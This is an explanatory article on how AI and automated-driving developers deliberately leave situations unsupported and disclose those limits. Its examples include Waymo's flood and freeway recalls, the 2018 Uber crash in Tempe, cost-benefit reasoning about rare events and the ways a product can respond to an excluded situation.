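# Situations AI developers choose not to support, and how they disclose them

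## What it means to leave a situation unsupported on purpose

AI developers choose not to support some situations because they are too rare or would cost too much to handle. For example, the maker of an eye-screening device may not intend it for certain patients, and the developer of a language model (software that reads and writes text) may support only a few languages. These situations still occur, and the people in them may not know about the developer's decision.

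Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, does not allow driverless trips in California "at this time" when there is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway". Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) otherwise allows the cars to drive within a mapped area on every type of road, at every speed limit, at all hours and in any rain or fog.

According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, practised losing traction on closed courses, and run winter simulations all year round. Its software could tell snow, slush, ice and bare road apart. Despite this experience, Waymo chose not to offer rides in such weather until it had finished validating the system.

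### The definition

A deliberate exclusion is a situation that the developer knows can occur and has chosen not to support. Supporting a situation means designing the product for it, testing the product in it and taking responsibility for the result. A situation can be excluded even if the product would handle it well. For example, a Waymo car might drive well on a snowy street, but snow would still be an exclusion if Waymo had chosen not to support it. The developer also doesn't have to write an exclusion down or tell anyone outside the company about it.

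An older example comes from operating systems, where a deadlock occurs when several running programs each wait for something that only another of them can provide, so none can proceed. Designers know how to prevent deadlocks, and how to detect them and recover, but the methods add a lot of overhead and deadlocks are rare. Unix and Windows therefore ignore the problem. Programmers call this strategy the ostrich algorithm, after the bird that supposedly buries its head in the sand. The name is a little unfair, because the designers considered the problem and decided that solving it wasn't worth the overhead. A robotaxi developer has less freedom to do the same, because a car that meets ice at speed has to do something, whereas a frozen computer can sit until its user restarts it.

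The same situation, such as a flooded road, can be an exclusion for one developer and a defect for another. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists the conditions approved for each company. Mercedes-Benz had permission for a system that drives on freeways in daytime at 40 mph, but not on flooded highways or in snowstorms or heavy fog, smoke or dust. Waymo's entry covered all rain, fog "and other conditions". On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and kept going.

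Waymo recalled its driving system in 3,791 vehicles. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo acknowledged that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop for floodwater. This is a known defect, because the developer knows of the failure and the product is supposed to handle the situation. It would be an unknown failure if nobody at the company had learned of it yet. Formally, Mercedes-Benz had neither problem, because it had never offered automated driving on flooded highways.

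A policy refusal looks similar from outside to a situation left unsupported because the system handles it poorly. A language model may be able to explain how to make a poison, but its developer trains it to decline. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the developer would lift the restriction if the system performed better. Waymo expects to drive in snow once its system is good enough, whereas a developer would have more reason to restrict a model that gave more accurate instructions for poisons. Motives can also be mixed, since a company that stops its chatbot from recommending drug doses may both doubt the chatbot's accuracy and fear being sued.

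Sometimes a regulator imposes the limit. According to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), California temporarily barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026. Three of the cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade. Waymo had chosen to support freeways, so the ban was not a developer's exclusion. Later that month, the company voluntarily paused its Bay Area service ahead of forecast storms and the year's highest tides. That pause meets both conditions of the definition, even though Waymo meant it to be temporary.

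### Hard cases

A developer can deliberately leave a situation unsupported without knowing how its product performs there. For example, a language-model company might know that people will write to its model in Quechua, but decide that paying testers who speak it would cost too much. Quechua is then a deliberate exclusion, because the company knows the situation will occur and has chosen not to test for it. Without tests, the company does not know whether the model writes excellent Quechua or gives dangerous medical advice in it, and a failure can go undetected for years.

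The answer changes if the company advertises Quechua anyway, because it has then put the language within the product's scope without doing the work to support it. California leaves carmakers less room to do this. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's rules for putting driverless cars into service, requires most manufacturers to complete at least 50,000 autonomous test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain" before they apply for a first permit. Completing those miles does not guarantee that the cars met every rare condition, though.

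A defect that the developer keeps putting off repairing is harder to classify. Delay alone does not make it an exclusion, because the product is still supposed to handle the situation and still goes into it. It becomes an exclusion when the developer takes the situation out of the product's scope and makes the product stay away from it. Waymo did this on the day of the flood, when it changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from places and times with a raised risk of a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo's 6 May recall report to NHTSA described these limits as an interim remedy and said the company was still developing the final one. Until the final remedy is ready, Waymo both admits the defect and excludes the situation.

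To some extent, this lets a developer clear its list of defects by redrawing a boundary, which is a good reason to keep the record of the defect next to the exclusion, as the recall report does. The new boundary also has to hold in practice. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several of the company's cars caused traffic jams during a November storm because they could not get through flooded streets. The April limits concerned faster roads, so they may not have applied to those streets.

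One department of a company may also know about a limitation that another does not. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for engineers from the University of York, gives the example of cameras that work poorly in bright sunlight at an oblique angle. Suppose a carmaker's camera engineers know about this and the people who write the owner's manual do not. If the engineers have designed the car not to drive itself into low sun, they have made a deliberate exclusion on the product's behalf, which the manual omits. If they have only noted the weakness in an internal file and the car still drives itself in those conditions, the company has a defect known to one department, not a deliberate exclusion.

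It is better to treat what one team knows as something the developer knows, even if the people who speak for the company did not know it. Doing otherwise would reward firms for keeping their teams apart, and the dazzled car behaves the same way no matter who at the company knew. This leaves open whether a court would agree.

### Three names for a stated boundary

Developers in different fields have their own terms for the line between supported and unsupported situations. For driving systems, the term is operational design domain, or ODD. The engineering body SAE International defines it in its standard J3016 as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including limits of place, time of day, environment and traffic. *OpenODD*, a draft language from the carmaker and supplier association ASAM for writing ODDs that computers can read, warns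 against the common mistake of confusing the ODD with the operational domain. The ODD describes what the designers intended the system to handle, while the operational domain is the world the car actually drives through, and the two usually differ. For example, snowfall puts a Waymo car outside its ODD but does not change the ODD itself.

Medical device makers state an intended use (what the device is for) and indications for use (the patients and conditions it is for). An eye-screening device, for example, might be for detecting one disease in adults with diabetes. AI model developers list out-of-scope uses, which they did not build or test the model for. Like a car's operational design domain (ODD), these terms mark the limits of what a developer supports. An ODD mostly concerns physical surroundings, some of which the car's sensors can check. An intended use concerns purposes and people,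 which a device may be unable to check, since a retinal image does not include the patient's medical history. Whether a use is out of scope often depends on what the user plans to do with the answer, which software can seldom detect.

ASAM concedes that a list of road and weather attributes can never be exhaustive, and asks only that every attribute on a chosen list be classified as inside or outside an ODD. A developer must also decide how to treat anything left off the list. In California's 2025 list, the delivery-robot company Nuro said its vehicles could handle dry or wet pavement, light rain, and light to moderate fog. Hail falls outside that description, although Nuro didn't mention it. Waymo's description covered everything the company didn't rule out, including floods.

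A boundary is therefore not quite the same as a deliberate exclusion. A wording like Nuro's also excludes situations that nobody at the company considered, and a developer cannot choose to leave out something it has not thought of. Unlike a permissive wording, the cautious wording still protects people from those situations, provided that the vehicle notices them. Hawkins points out that when developers omit an important condition from the ODD, they may never consider it in their safety work, and it can turn up later as an unexpected hazard. Hawkins also notes that a very detailed ODD can grow too large to work with.

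### Where exclusions fall in ISO 21448

Carmakers have a standard, ISO 21448, for sorting what they know from what they do not. It deals with cars that cause danger while every part works as built, whereas the older ISO 26262 deals with electrical and electronic parts that break. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), ISO 21448 covers two kinds of weakness, incomplete requirements and technical limitations. Either can have no effect until a particular circumstance, called the triggering condition, exposes it. In Waymo's recall, the weakness was that the system slowed without stopping, and the triggering condition was deep water on a fast road.

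Engineers who follow the standard assign each relevant driving scenario to one of four areas, based on whether they know of the scenario and whether it would make the car behave dangerously.

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: heavy rain that the car handles in tests | Area 4: an odd junction nobody considered, which the car handles |
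| **Hazardous** | Area 2: a flooded fast road, once Waymo knew how its cars behaved there | Area 3: a danger that nobody has yet identified |

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers must assess the risk of scenarios in the known areas explicitly, and show by statistical testing that the risk from those in the unknown areas is low enough. The developer accepts the risk that remains, called the residual risk. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not how dangerous they are, so one scenario in Area 2 can matter more than a thousand others. The literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur.

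A developer has to know of a situation to exclude it deliberately, so a deliberate exclusion belongs in one of the two known areas. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which discusses an earlier version of the standard, puts everything outside the ODD among the known and unsafe situations. That fits snow if the car would keep driving through it. But a scenario counts as hazardous only when it leads to dangerous behaviour, and a car that notices the snow and stops somewhere safe has not behaved dangerously. Snow therefore starts in Area 2 (known and unsafe), and stating the exclusion in a document does not change that. The developer moves it to Area 1 (known and safe) by giving the car a reliable fallback, a way to stop or hand over when it cannot continue.

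The Quechua case fits the scheme less well because its developer knows that the situation exists but not whether it is hazardous, and the table has no category for that. Broad exclusions can also protect against unknown hazards. A company that keeps its cars off all snowy roads avoids both the dangers of snow it has identified and those it has not.

### Who is involved, and what to ask

Four parties have a stake in an exclusion. The developer builds the product and decides what to leave out. The deployer puts the product to use, as a hospital does with a screening device or a software firm with a language model inside its own app. The user operates the product or relies on what it does. Overseers are the regulators, legislators and other public bodies responsible for the product's safety. Waymo is both developer and deployer, and its overseers include the California DMV, the state's Public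 Utilities Commission and NHTSA. In medicine the roles usually belong to separate organisations, so information about an exclusion has to pass between more of them.

Whether a developer has good grounds for excluding a situation depends on how often it comes up, how much harm follows, how much support would cost and who bears the consequences. A driverless car developer may have good grounds for excluding snow in San Francisco, because it rarely settles on the streets there and a stranded passenger can usually find another way home. A developer would need a stronger reason to leave out a language with millions of speakers, since that situation isn't rare.

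The product also has to recognise when it is in an unsupported situation. California requires manufacturers to certify that they have designed their cars so that they cannot drive themselves outside their operational design domain (ODD). Waymo designs its system to reach a stable stopped state, called a minimal risk condition, when it meets conditions beyond its limits. By contrast, a language model may simply answer a question in an unsupported language.

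California DMV rules require manufacturers to identify the common conditions in which their cars cannot drive themselves, or cannot do so reliably, and to describe how the cars will react. Waymo's August 2026 statement mentions snow and ice but not floods, though it includes a general provision that the company may restrict operations in certain weather. The flood limits that Waymo adopted in April appear in the recall report, which went to a different regulator.

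A written exclusion helps only if the right people learn of it. In California, a manufacturer must send local authorities a notice listing the ODD, the roads its cars will use, and the days and hours of operation. Anyone who buys or leases a driverless car must first accept an agreement about what the car can and cannot do. Waymo told NHTSA that it had no owners to notify about the flood recall because it owned every affected car. Notifying owners therefore does not reach the passengers.

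## How developers decide which situations to leave out

A developer that leaves a situation out saves the cost of supporting it and accepts the losses when the situation occurs. In its simplest form, the decision compares the two. The developer should support the situation if

n × p × L > c

Here n is how much use the product will get over its life, such as the miles a fleet will drive or the patients a clinic will screen, and p is the chance of the situation arising per mile or per patient. L is the loss that support would avoid each time the situation arises, and c is the cost of building and validating that support.

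Suppose a type of road closure confuses a robotaxi once every 2 million miles, and each encounter costs $20,000 in delays and damage. These closures then cost an average of one cent per mile. Adding support for them would cost $1 million, and the developer expects to run the service for three years, so whether support is worth the cost depends on how far the fleet drives in that time.

| Miles a year | Encounters in three years | Expected loss | Cheaper choice |
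|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.5 | $30,000 | Leave it out |
| 33 million | about 50 | about $1 million | Either |
| 100 million | 150 | $3 million | Support it |
| 941 million | about 1,400 | about $28 million | Support it |

The last row uses the size of a real fleet, New York's 13,437 licensed taxis, which Koopman and Wagner (2016) estimated in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* drive 941 million miles a year together. The closure is no more common or costly in that row than in the others, so the fleet's growth alone reverses the decision to exclude it. A developer that never repeats the calculation can keep an exclusion long after it stops making sense.

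Waymo had a similar problem during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and they worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights in a day, which created a backlog of requests, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams. Waymo then began changing the checks "to match our current scale".

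The power cut also exposes a weakness in the formula, which treats every encounter as separate. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, the engineer Philip Koopman points out that if 98% of a company's cars can cope with dead traffic lights, 20 cars in a fleet of 1,000 cannot. If those 20 get stuck in one city on the same evening, they can do far more than 20 times the damage of one stuck car.

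### Why small exclusions add up

If 1,000 kinds of event each happen once in 100 million miles, a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year will meet each kind about once a year. It will meet about 1,000 of these events in total, or one every 100,000 miles. At $20,000 an encounter, each kind costs $60,000 over three years, and no developer would spend $1 million to support it. But all 1,000 kinds together cost $60 million over the same three years.

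Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, calls this pattern a heavy tail, meaning a huge number of events that are each very rare but together too common to ignore. Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles on average. One car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, its developer has seen every kind about ten times and, with luck, has fixed them all. The other car faces 100,000 kinds, each arising once in 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

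The figures are hypothetical, and the 2018 slides put a question mark after the suggestion that real roads have a heavy tail. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that if they do, a developer may never reach acceptable safety by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them one at a time. Most of Koopman's surprises are failures nobody has thought of yet, rather than deliberate exclusions. But passengers are exposed to both, so every known situation a developer leaves out adds to a risk the developer cannot fully measure.

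Supporting all 1,000 kinds of event separately would cost $1 billion and save $60 million, so the developer should look for a measure that covers many at once. For example, a $10 million system that detected unfamiliar situations and stopped the car safely would be worth building if it prevented even half of the losses. Robotaxi companies also rely on remote staff to help with unfamiliar situations. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that these staff are essential to safety, and that companies need enough of them to handle a surge in demand, such as during a power cut.

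Leaving out one situation can also make the product worse at others. Koopman's team once tested a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or around construction sites. People wear yellow in other situations too, so the system could also miss them there.

### When support makes the product worse

Supporting a rare situation can cause harm in common ones. Suppose the robotaxi developer adds a detector that catches every real road closure but also makes the car brake hard for a nonexistent one once every 100,000 miles. That is 20 false alarms for every real closure. If each false alarm costs an average of $1,500 in delays and rear-end collisions, false alarms cost 1.5 cents per mile, while the detector saves only one cent per mile. The developer would lose money at any fleet size, and more as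 the fleet grew.

To account for this, the developer can subtract the cost of false alarms:

n × (p × L − f × F) > c

where f is the rate of false alarms and F is the cost of each. A similar trade-off arises when a developer chooses how confident a model must be before it gives an answer.

Money spent on support may also achieve nothing. Koopman warns that retraining a machine-learning system on a situation it handles badly does not always work, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. If the $1 million has a 50% chance of producing a working fix, spending it is worthwhile only if the expected loss exceeds $2 million.

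### Whose losses count

A company has a reason to count only the losses it will pay for. Suppose the developer bears $5,000 of the $20,000 lost at each road closure, and people stuck behind the car bear the rest. The developer of the fleet driving 100 million miles a year would then lose $750,000 over three years, less than the $1 million needed for support, although the total loss is $3 million. Liability can push some of the cost back onto the company. The engineer Philip Koopman told Congress that companies had significant incentives to cut corners on safety at the expense of other road users (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023).

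A developer that counts everyone's losses still has to consider who bears them. Koopman and Widen argue that driverless cars must not only be safer on average but also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and avoid driving negligently. In *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2024) contrasts these requirements with an approach that accepts any risk a company can insure. Insurance can compensate an injured pedestrian, but that doesn't make it fair to put pedestrians in more danger so that passengers are safer.

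Some supporters of driverless cars reply that deploying a technology that saves lives overall is a moral imperative, and that extra conditions could delay it. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman treats a reduction in total harm as only the starting point. Fairness matters especially for deliberate exclusions, because the formula is biased against small groups. A rare disability or a language with few speakers has a low p, however badly the people affected need the product.

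### Estimating the chance of a rare event

The developer also has to know p, which is hard to estimate for the situations it is most tempted to leave out. A fleet that drives 1 million miles a year has about a 60% chance of getting through its first year without meeting the road closure. Suppose it later meets three closures in 6 million miles. Its best estimate would be one in 2 million miles, which is correct, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 700,000 miles to one in 10 million. For a fleet driving 100 million miles a year, the expected loss over three years could then be anywhere from about $600,000 to $9 million, so the developer could not tell whether the $1 million was worth spending.

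Deaths are rarer still. RAND, an American research organisation, reported 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013 and nearly 3 trillion miles driven a year, or about one death per 90 million miles. Koopman and Wagner's rule of thumb is to test for at least three times the distance between crashes, which here means about 275 million miles. If a car drove that far without killing anyone, its developer could be about 95% confident that it was no deadlier than the average human driver. The developer might not be able to count all those miles, though, because every software update and every change in the car's surroundings can invalidate earlier experience (Koopman, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025).

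A low count can also result from the exclusion itself. If a chatbot answers badly in Quechua, its speakers may switch to Spanish or give up, and the company's records will then show little demand for Quechua.

Severity can matter more than frequency. An event that causes a $10 million loss once in 100 million miles is 50 times rarer than the road closure, but it costs an average of ten cents per mile instead of one. The developer may have no record of such an event. Koopman compares this to estimating lottery payouts from a million tickets, which would probably not include a top prize.

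Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that companies will probably have to launch without enough data to be sure their cars are safe. They propose that a company combine a practical amount of testing with rigorous engineering and a good safety culture, and commit to learning from what happens on the road. A developer could apply this by deciding in advance how many encounters with an excluded situation would make it reconsider the exclusion.

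### Limits on acceptable risk

Safety engineers don't usually weigh lives and repair bills dollar for dollar. A principle from British safety law, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), requires a developer to keep reducing risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose that "grossly more" means three times as much, and that leaving out the road closure would cost a fleet that drives 20 million miles a year $600,000 over three years. Support costs $1 million, so the simple formula would let the developer leave the closure out, but ALARP would require support at any price up to $1.8 million. In practice the multiple isn't fixed, so the developer and its regulator may disagree about whether support is required.

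The car-safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 define safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards. This definition sets a limit without specifying where it lies, and a cost calculation cannot override that limit. For example, a developer that knew its cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses could hardly defend this by showing that children were seldom there.

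Other criteria compare the product with the risks people already face. A car has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm than human drivers would in comparable conditions. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* (Koopman, 2023) also lists minimum endogenous mortality, which requires that a new system have only a minimal effect on people's overall risk. However, an average can hide the danger of a situation the developer left out. A car that is much safer than a human driver in clear weather but much less safe in fog could still have a positive risk balance over the year.

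Developers can often meet these limits without supporting the situation, by keeping the product out of it.

### The case for a narrow launch

A developer that launches a product for only a few well-understood situations can test it properly in those situations and avoid exposing people to its failures in others. Hawkins advises narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a product is designed to operate in, further when a developer cannot demonstrate enough safety within it.

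*A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles* (Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri) suggests excluding unsafe conditions before testing begins, which leaves less to test. In the paper's example, United Nations rules require a car that keeps its lane at up to 130 km/h to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead. In a driving simulator, a camera's range was 204.8 metres by day but only 135 metres at night. Adding a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, raised the night range to 193.4 metres, so the developer could either exclude night driving or add the lidar. A real camera would give different figures, but the method gives the developer a specific reason for excluding a condition and shows what would be needed to support it.

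Waymo's difficulties on freeways are an argument for supporting only a few situations at first. Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In June 2026 it recalled more than 3,800 cars because they might enter closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). The problem continued despite corrective measures, and the California DMV cited "recurring incursions" when it banned Waymo from freeways in November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country, though it said the incidents at the Highway 101 construction site had caused no injuries or collisions.

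Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California for the second time that year. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that later in November the company recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. A developer cannot exclude only closures, which are a small part of freeway driving, unless its cars reliably recognise them. Until they do, leaving out freeways altogether may be the only exclusion that works.

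A narrow launch has drawbacks too. Someone who cannot take a robotaxi on the freeway may drive instead, perhaps while tired, or take the robotaxi through streets full of pedestrians. Whether a narrow launch is safer therefore depends partly on what people do when the product doesn't support their trip. The developer also learns little about conditions its product never enters.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

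On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had excluded highways, heavy rain and snow from its tests there, but the crash happened on a dry city street within the car's operational design domain (ODD). The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

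| Time relative to impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The system switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and did not predict that she would cross the car's path |
| 1.2 seconds before | The system recognised an emergency and began suppressing braking |
| 0.2 seconds before | Suppression ended; the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
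| 0.02 seconds before | The operator took the steering wheel, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked |

Uber worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently, so it designed the car to suppress braking for one second in an emergency. This gave the system time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to take over. Uber also designed the car not to brake hard just to soften the impact if it could not avoid a crash within its braking limits.

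At the system's maximum braking, a car travelling at 43 mph needs about 27 metres to stop, and this one had about 22 metres left when the system identified the emergency. Braking immediately, instead of suppressing braking for a second, would have reduced the speed of the impact. But the best chance to avoid a crash came in the preceding 4.4 seconds, when the system had detected Herzberg but had not determined her path.

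Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car. Early accounts treated the two braking decisions as one. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted NTSB's preliminary explanation that emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* later gave separate reasons for disabling Volvo's system. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

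It is less clear whether Uber chose to leave out people crossing between junctions. The Vehicle Automation Report states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to NTSB's final report, the system never treated pedestrians away from a crosswalk as intending to cross, but it could predict a crossing from a person's movement if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it often treated her as stationary.

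Uber knew that people crossed there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers. The training suggests that Uber was relying on the operators to deal with them. The company seems to have overlooked how the changing classifications, the missing assumption about crossing and the limits on braking would interact. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

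The plan depended on an attentive operator. In late 2017 Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one, partly to run more cars. In the months before the crash, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show and looked down from about six seconds to about one second before impact. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

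When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. The new software no longer suppressed braking, and it could brake hard even when it could not avoid a crash. It could also predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, and it kept a person's earlier positions when it reclassified them. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, this software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

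Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but it was testing at much lower speeds than before. It also changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

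## What the product does when an excluded situation arises

When an excluded situation arises anyway, the product may respond in any of six ways, which the table lists from the firmest limit to no limit.

| Response | What the product must detect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| It will not start there | Place, time or weather, before it starts | Conditions change later, or the data are wrong |
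| It stops | The situation, and a safe place to stop | It stops too late or gets in the way |
| It asks a remote person | Its own uncertainty | The person is slow or wrong |
| It abstains | That its answer is too likely to be wrong | It is confident and wrong |
| It warns the user and continues | The situation, unless the warning is always on | The user misses or ignores the warning |
| It continues without noticing | Nothing | Nobody learns of the problem until someone gets hurt |

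A product can combine these responses. A robotaxi might send a question to a remote assistant, wait for a reply and pull over if none comes. The strictest response isn't always the safest. A car on a railway crossing should keep going even if it has just driven into snow it isn't designed to handle.

### Keeping the product out

A developer can enforce a limit most reliably before the product starts. If a robotaxi company leaves a road off its cars' map, the cars will never plan a route along it. This works well for places because they don't move. But weather can change within minutes, so the company has to forecast it, and some cars will already be on the road when a forecast turns out to be wrong.

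On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car detected floodwater but did not stop. It appears to be the empty car that was lost in San Antonio, where floodwater swept a Waymo vehicle into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo gave no cause in its recall report to NHTSA. A rule for stopping is hard to set because a car that brakes sharply for every deep-looking puddle on a 40 mph road may get hit from behind.

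Waymo applied its interim remedy, the map and weather limits, to all 3,791 cars the same day. A month later, on 20 May, another empty car got stuck on a flooded street in Midtown Atlanta. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* blamed a software patch that had not worked. But the remedy consisted only of those limits, so the car probably still had the original defect. The limits may also not have covered that street, since they were for faster roads. The next day Waymo halted its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. It had already paused service in San Antonio in late April.

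Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that National Weather Service alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. It did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. No forecast would warn of such a flood, so the car would have to detect the water and stop by itself.

The recall report describes no final remedy. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe one in an amended report. In November the company was still suspending service because of floods. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that it did so in the Bay Area on 18 November because of heavy rain and local flooding. Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides*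 (2026) reports that the pause ahead of the high tides followed five days later.

In its June recall of 3,871 vehicles, Waymo again responded to a defect by excluding the situations where it could occur, this time much more broadly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

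On 16 June Waymo began installing new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

After Waymo put freeways back within the product's scope, the defect recurred. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. By the end of November, the cars were off the freeways again while Waymo worked on another remedy.

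Waymo can exclude freeways more easily than flooded streets. Its cars can avoid every freeway because all freeways are on the map, though this makes trips slower. Maps don't show which streets will flood on a given evening, so to avoid floods as reliably, Waymo has to stop serving a whole city whenever heavy rain is likely, which is roughly what it did in November.

### Stopping

A car already in an excluded situation has to detect this and then find somewhere safe to stop. The stopped state is called a "minimal risk condition", which can mislead because the risk depends on where the car stops.

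A passenger in the Atlanta storm told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that a Waymo taxi tried to pull over in a church car park, which was also flooded, and got stuck there. The car apparently detected that it should stop driving but not that the car park was just as unsafe. According to the passenger, a customer service agent then had to reverse the car. Waymo replied that nobody can drive its cars remotely and that its staff can only suggest manoeuvres.

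On 18 November, water spouting from manholes flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still open. This was better than the April car's response, since the vehicle wasn't swept away. But the stopped car held up the drivers behind it, and the delay could have been far more serious for an ambulance in the same queue.

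A developer can reduce these failures by planning the stop earlier. For example, a car could look for a dry side street as soon as its sensors detect heavy rain, while it still has several to choose from. But it would then often stop when the street ahead was passable, which is again the problem of false alarms.

### Asking a remote person

When a robotaxi meets an unfamiliar situation, it usually sends pictures and a question to a remote assistant. The assistant sends back advice, and the car's own software does the driving. Tesla is an exception, since its assistants can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports these details and draws on letters from seven companies. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need this help.

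The car has to detect that it needs help and then receive an answer in time. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those overseas, who make up half of its remote workforce. A car travelling at 35 mph covers about four metres in 250 milliseconds, though the delay matters much less if the car has already stopped. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote advice.

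Several companies design their cars to pull over if the connection fails or becomes too slow. As Markey's office points out, this assumes the car can find a safe place to stop without the help it was waiting for.

#### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out while it picked up children on the other side of the road. The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that does not yet give a probable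 cause.

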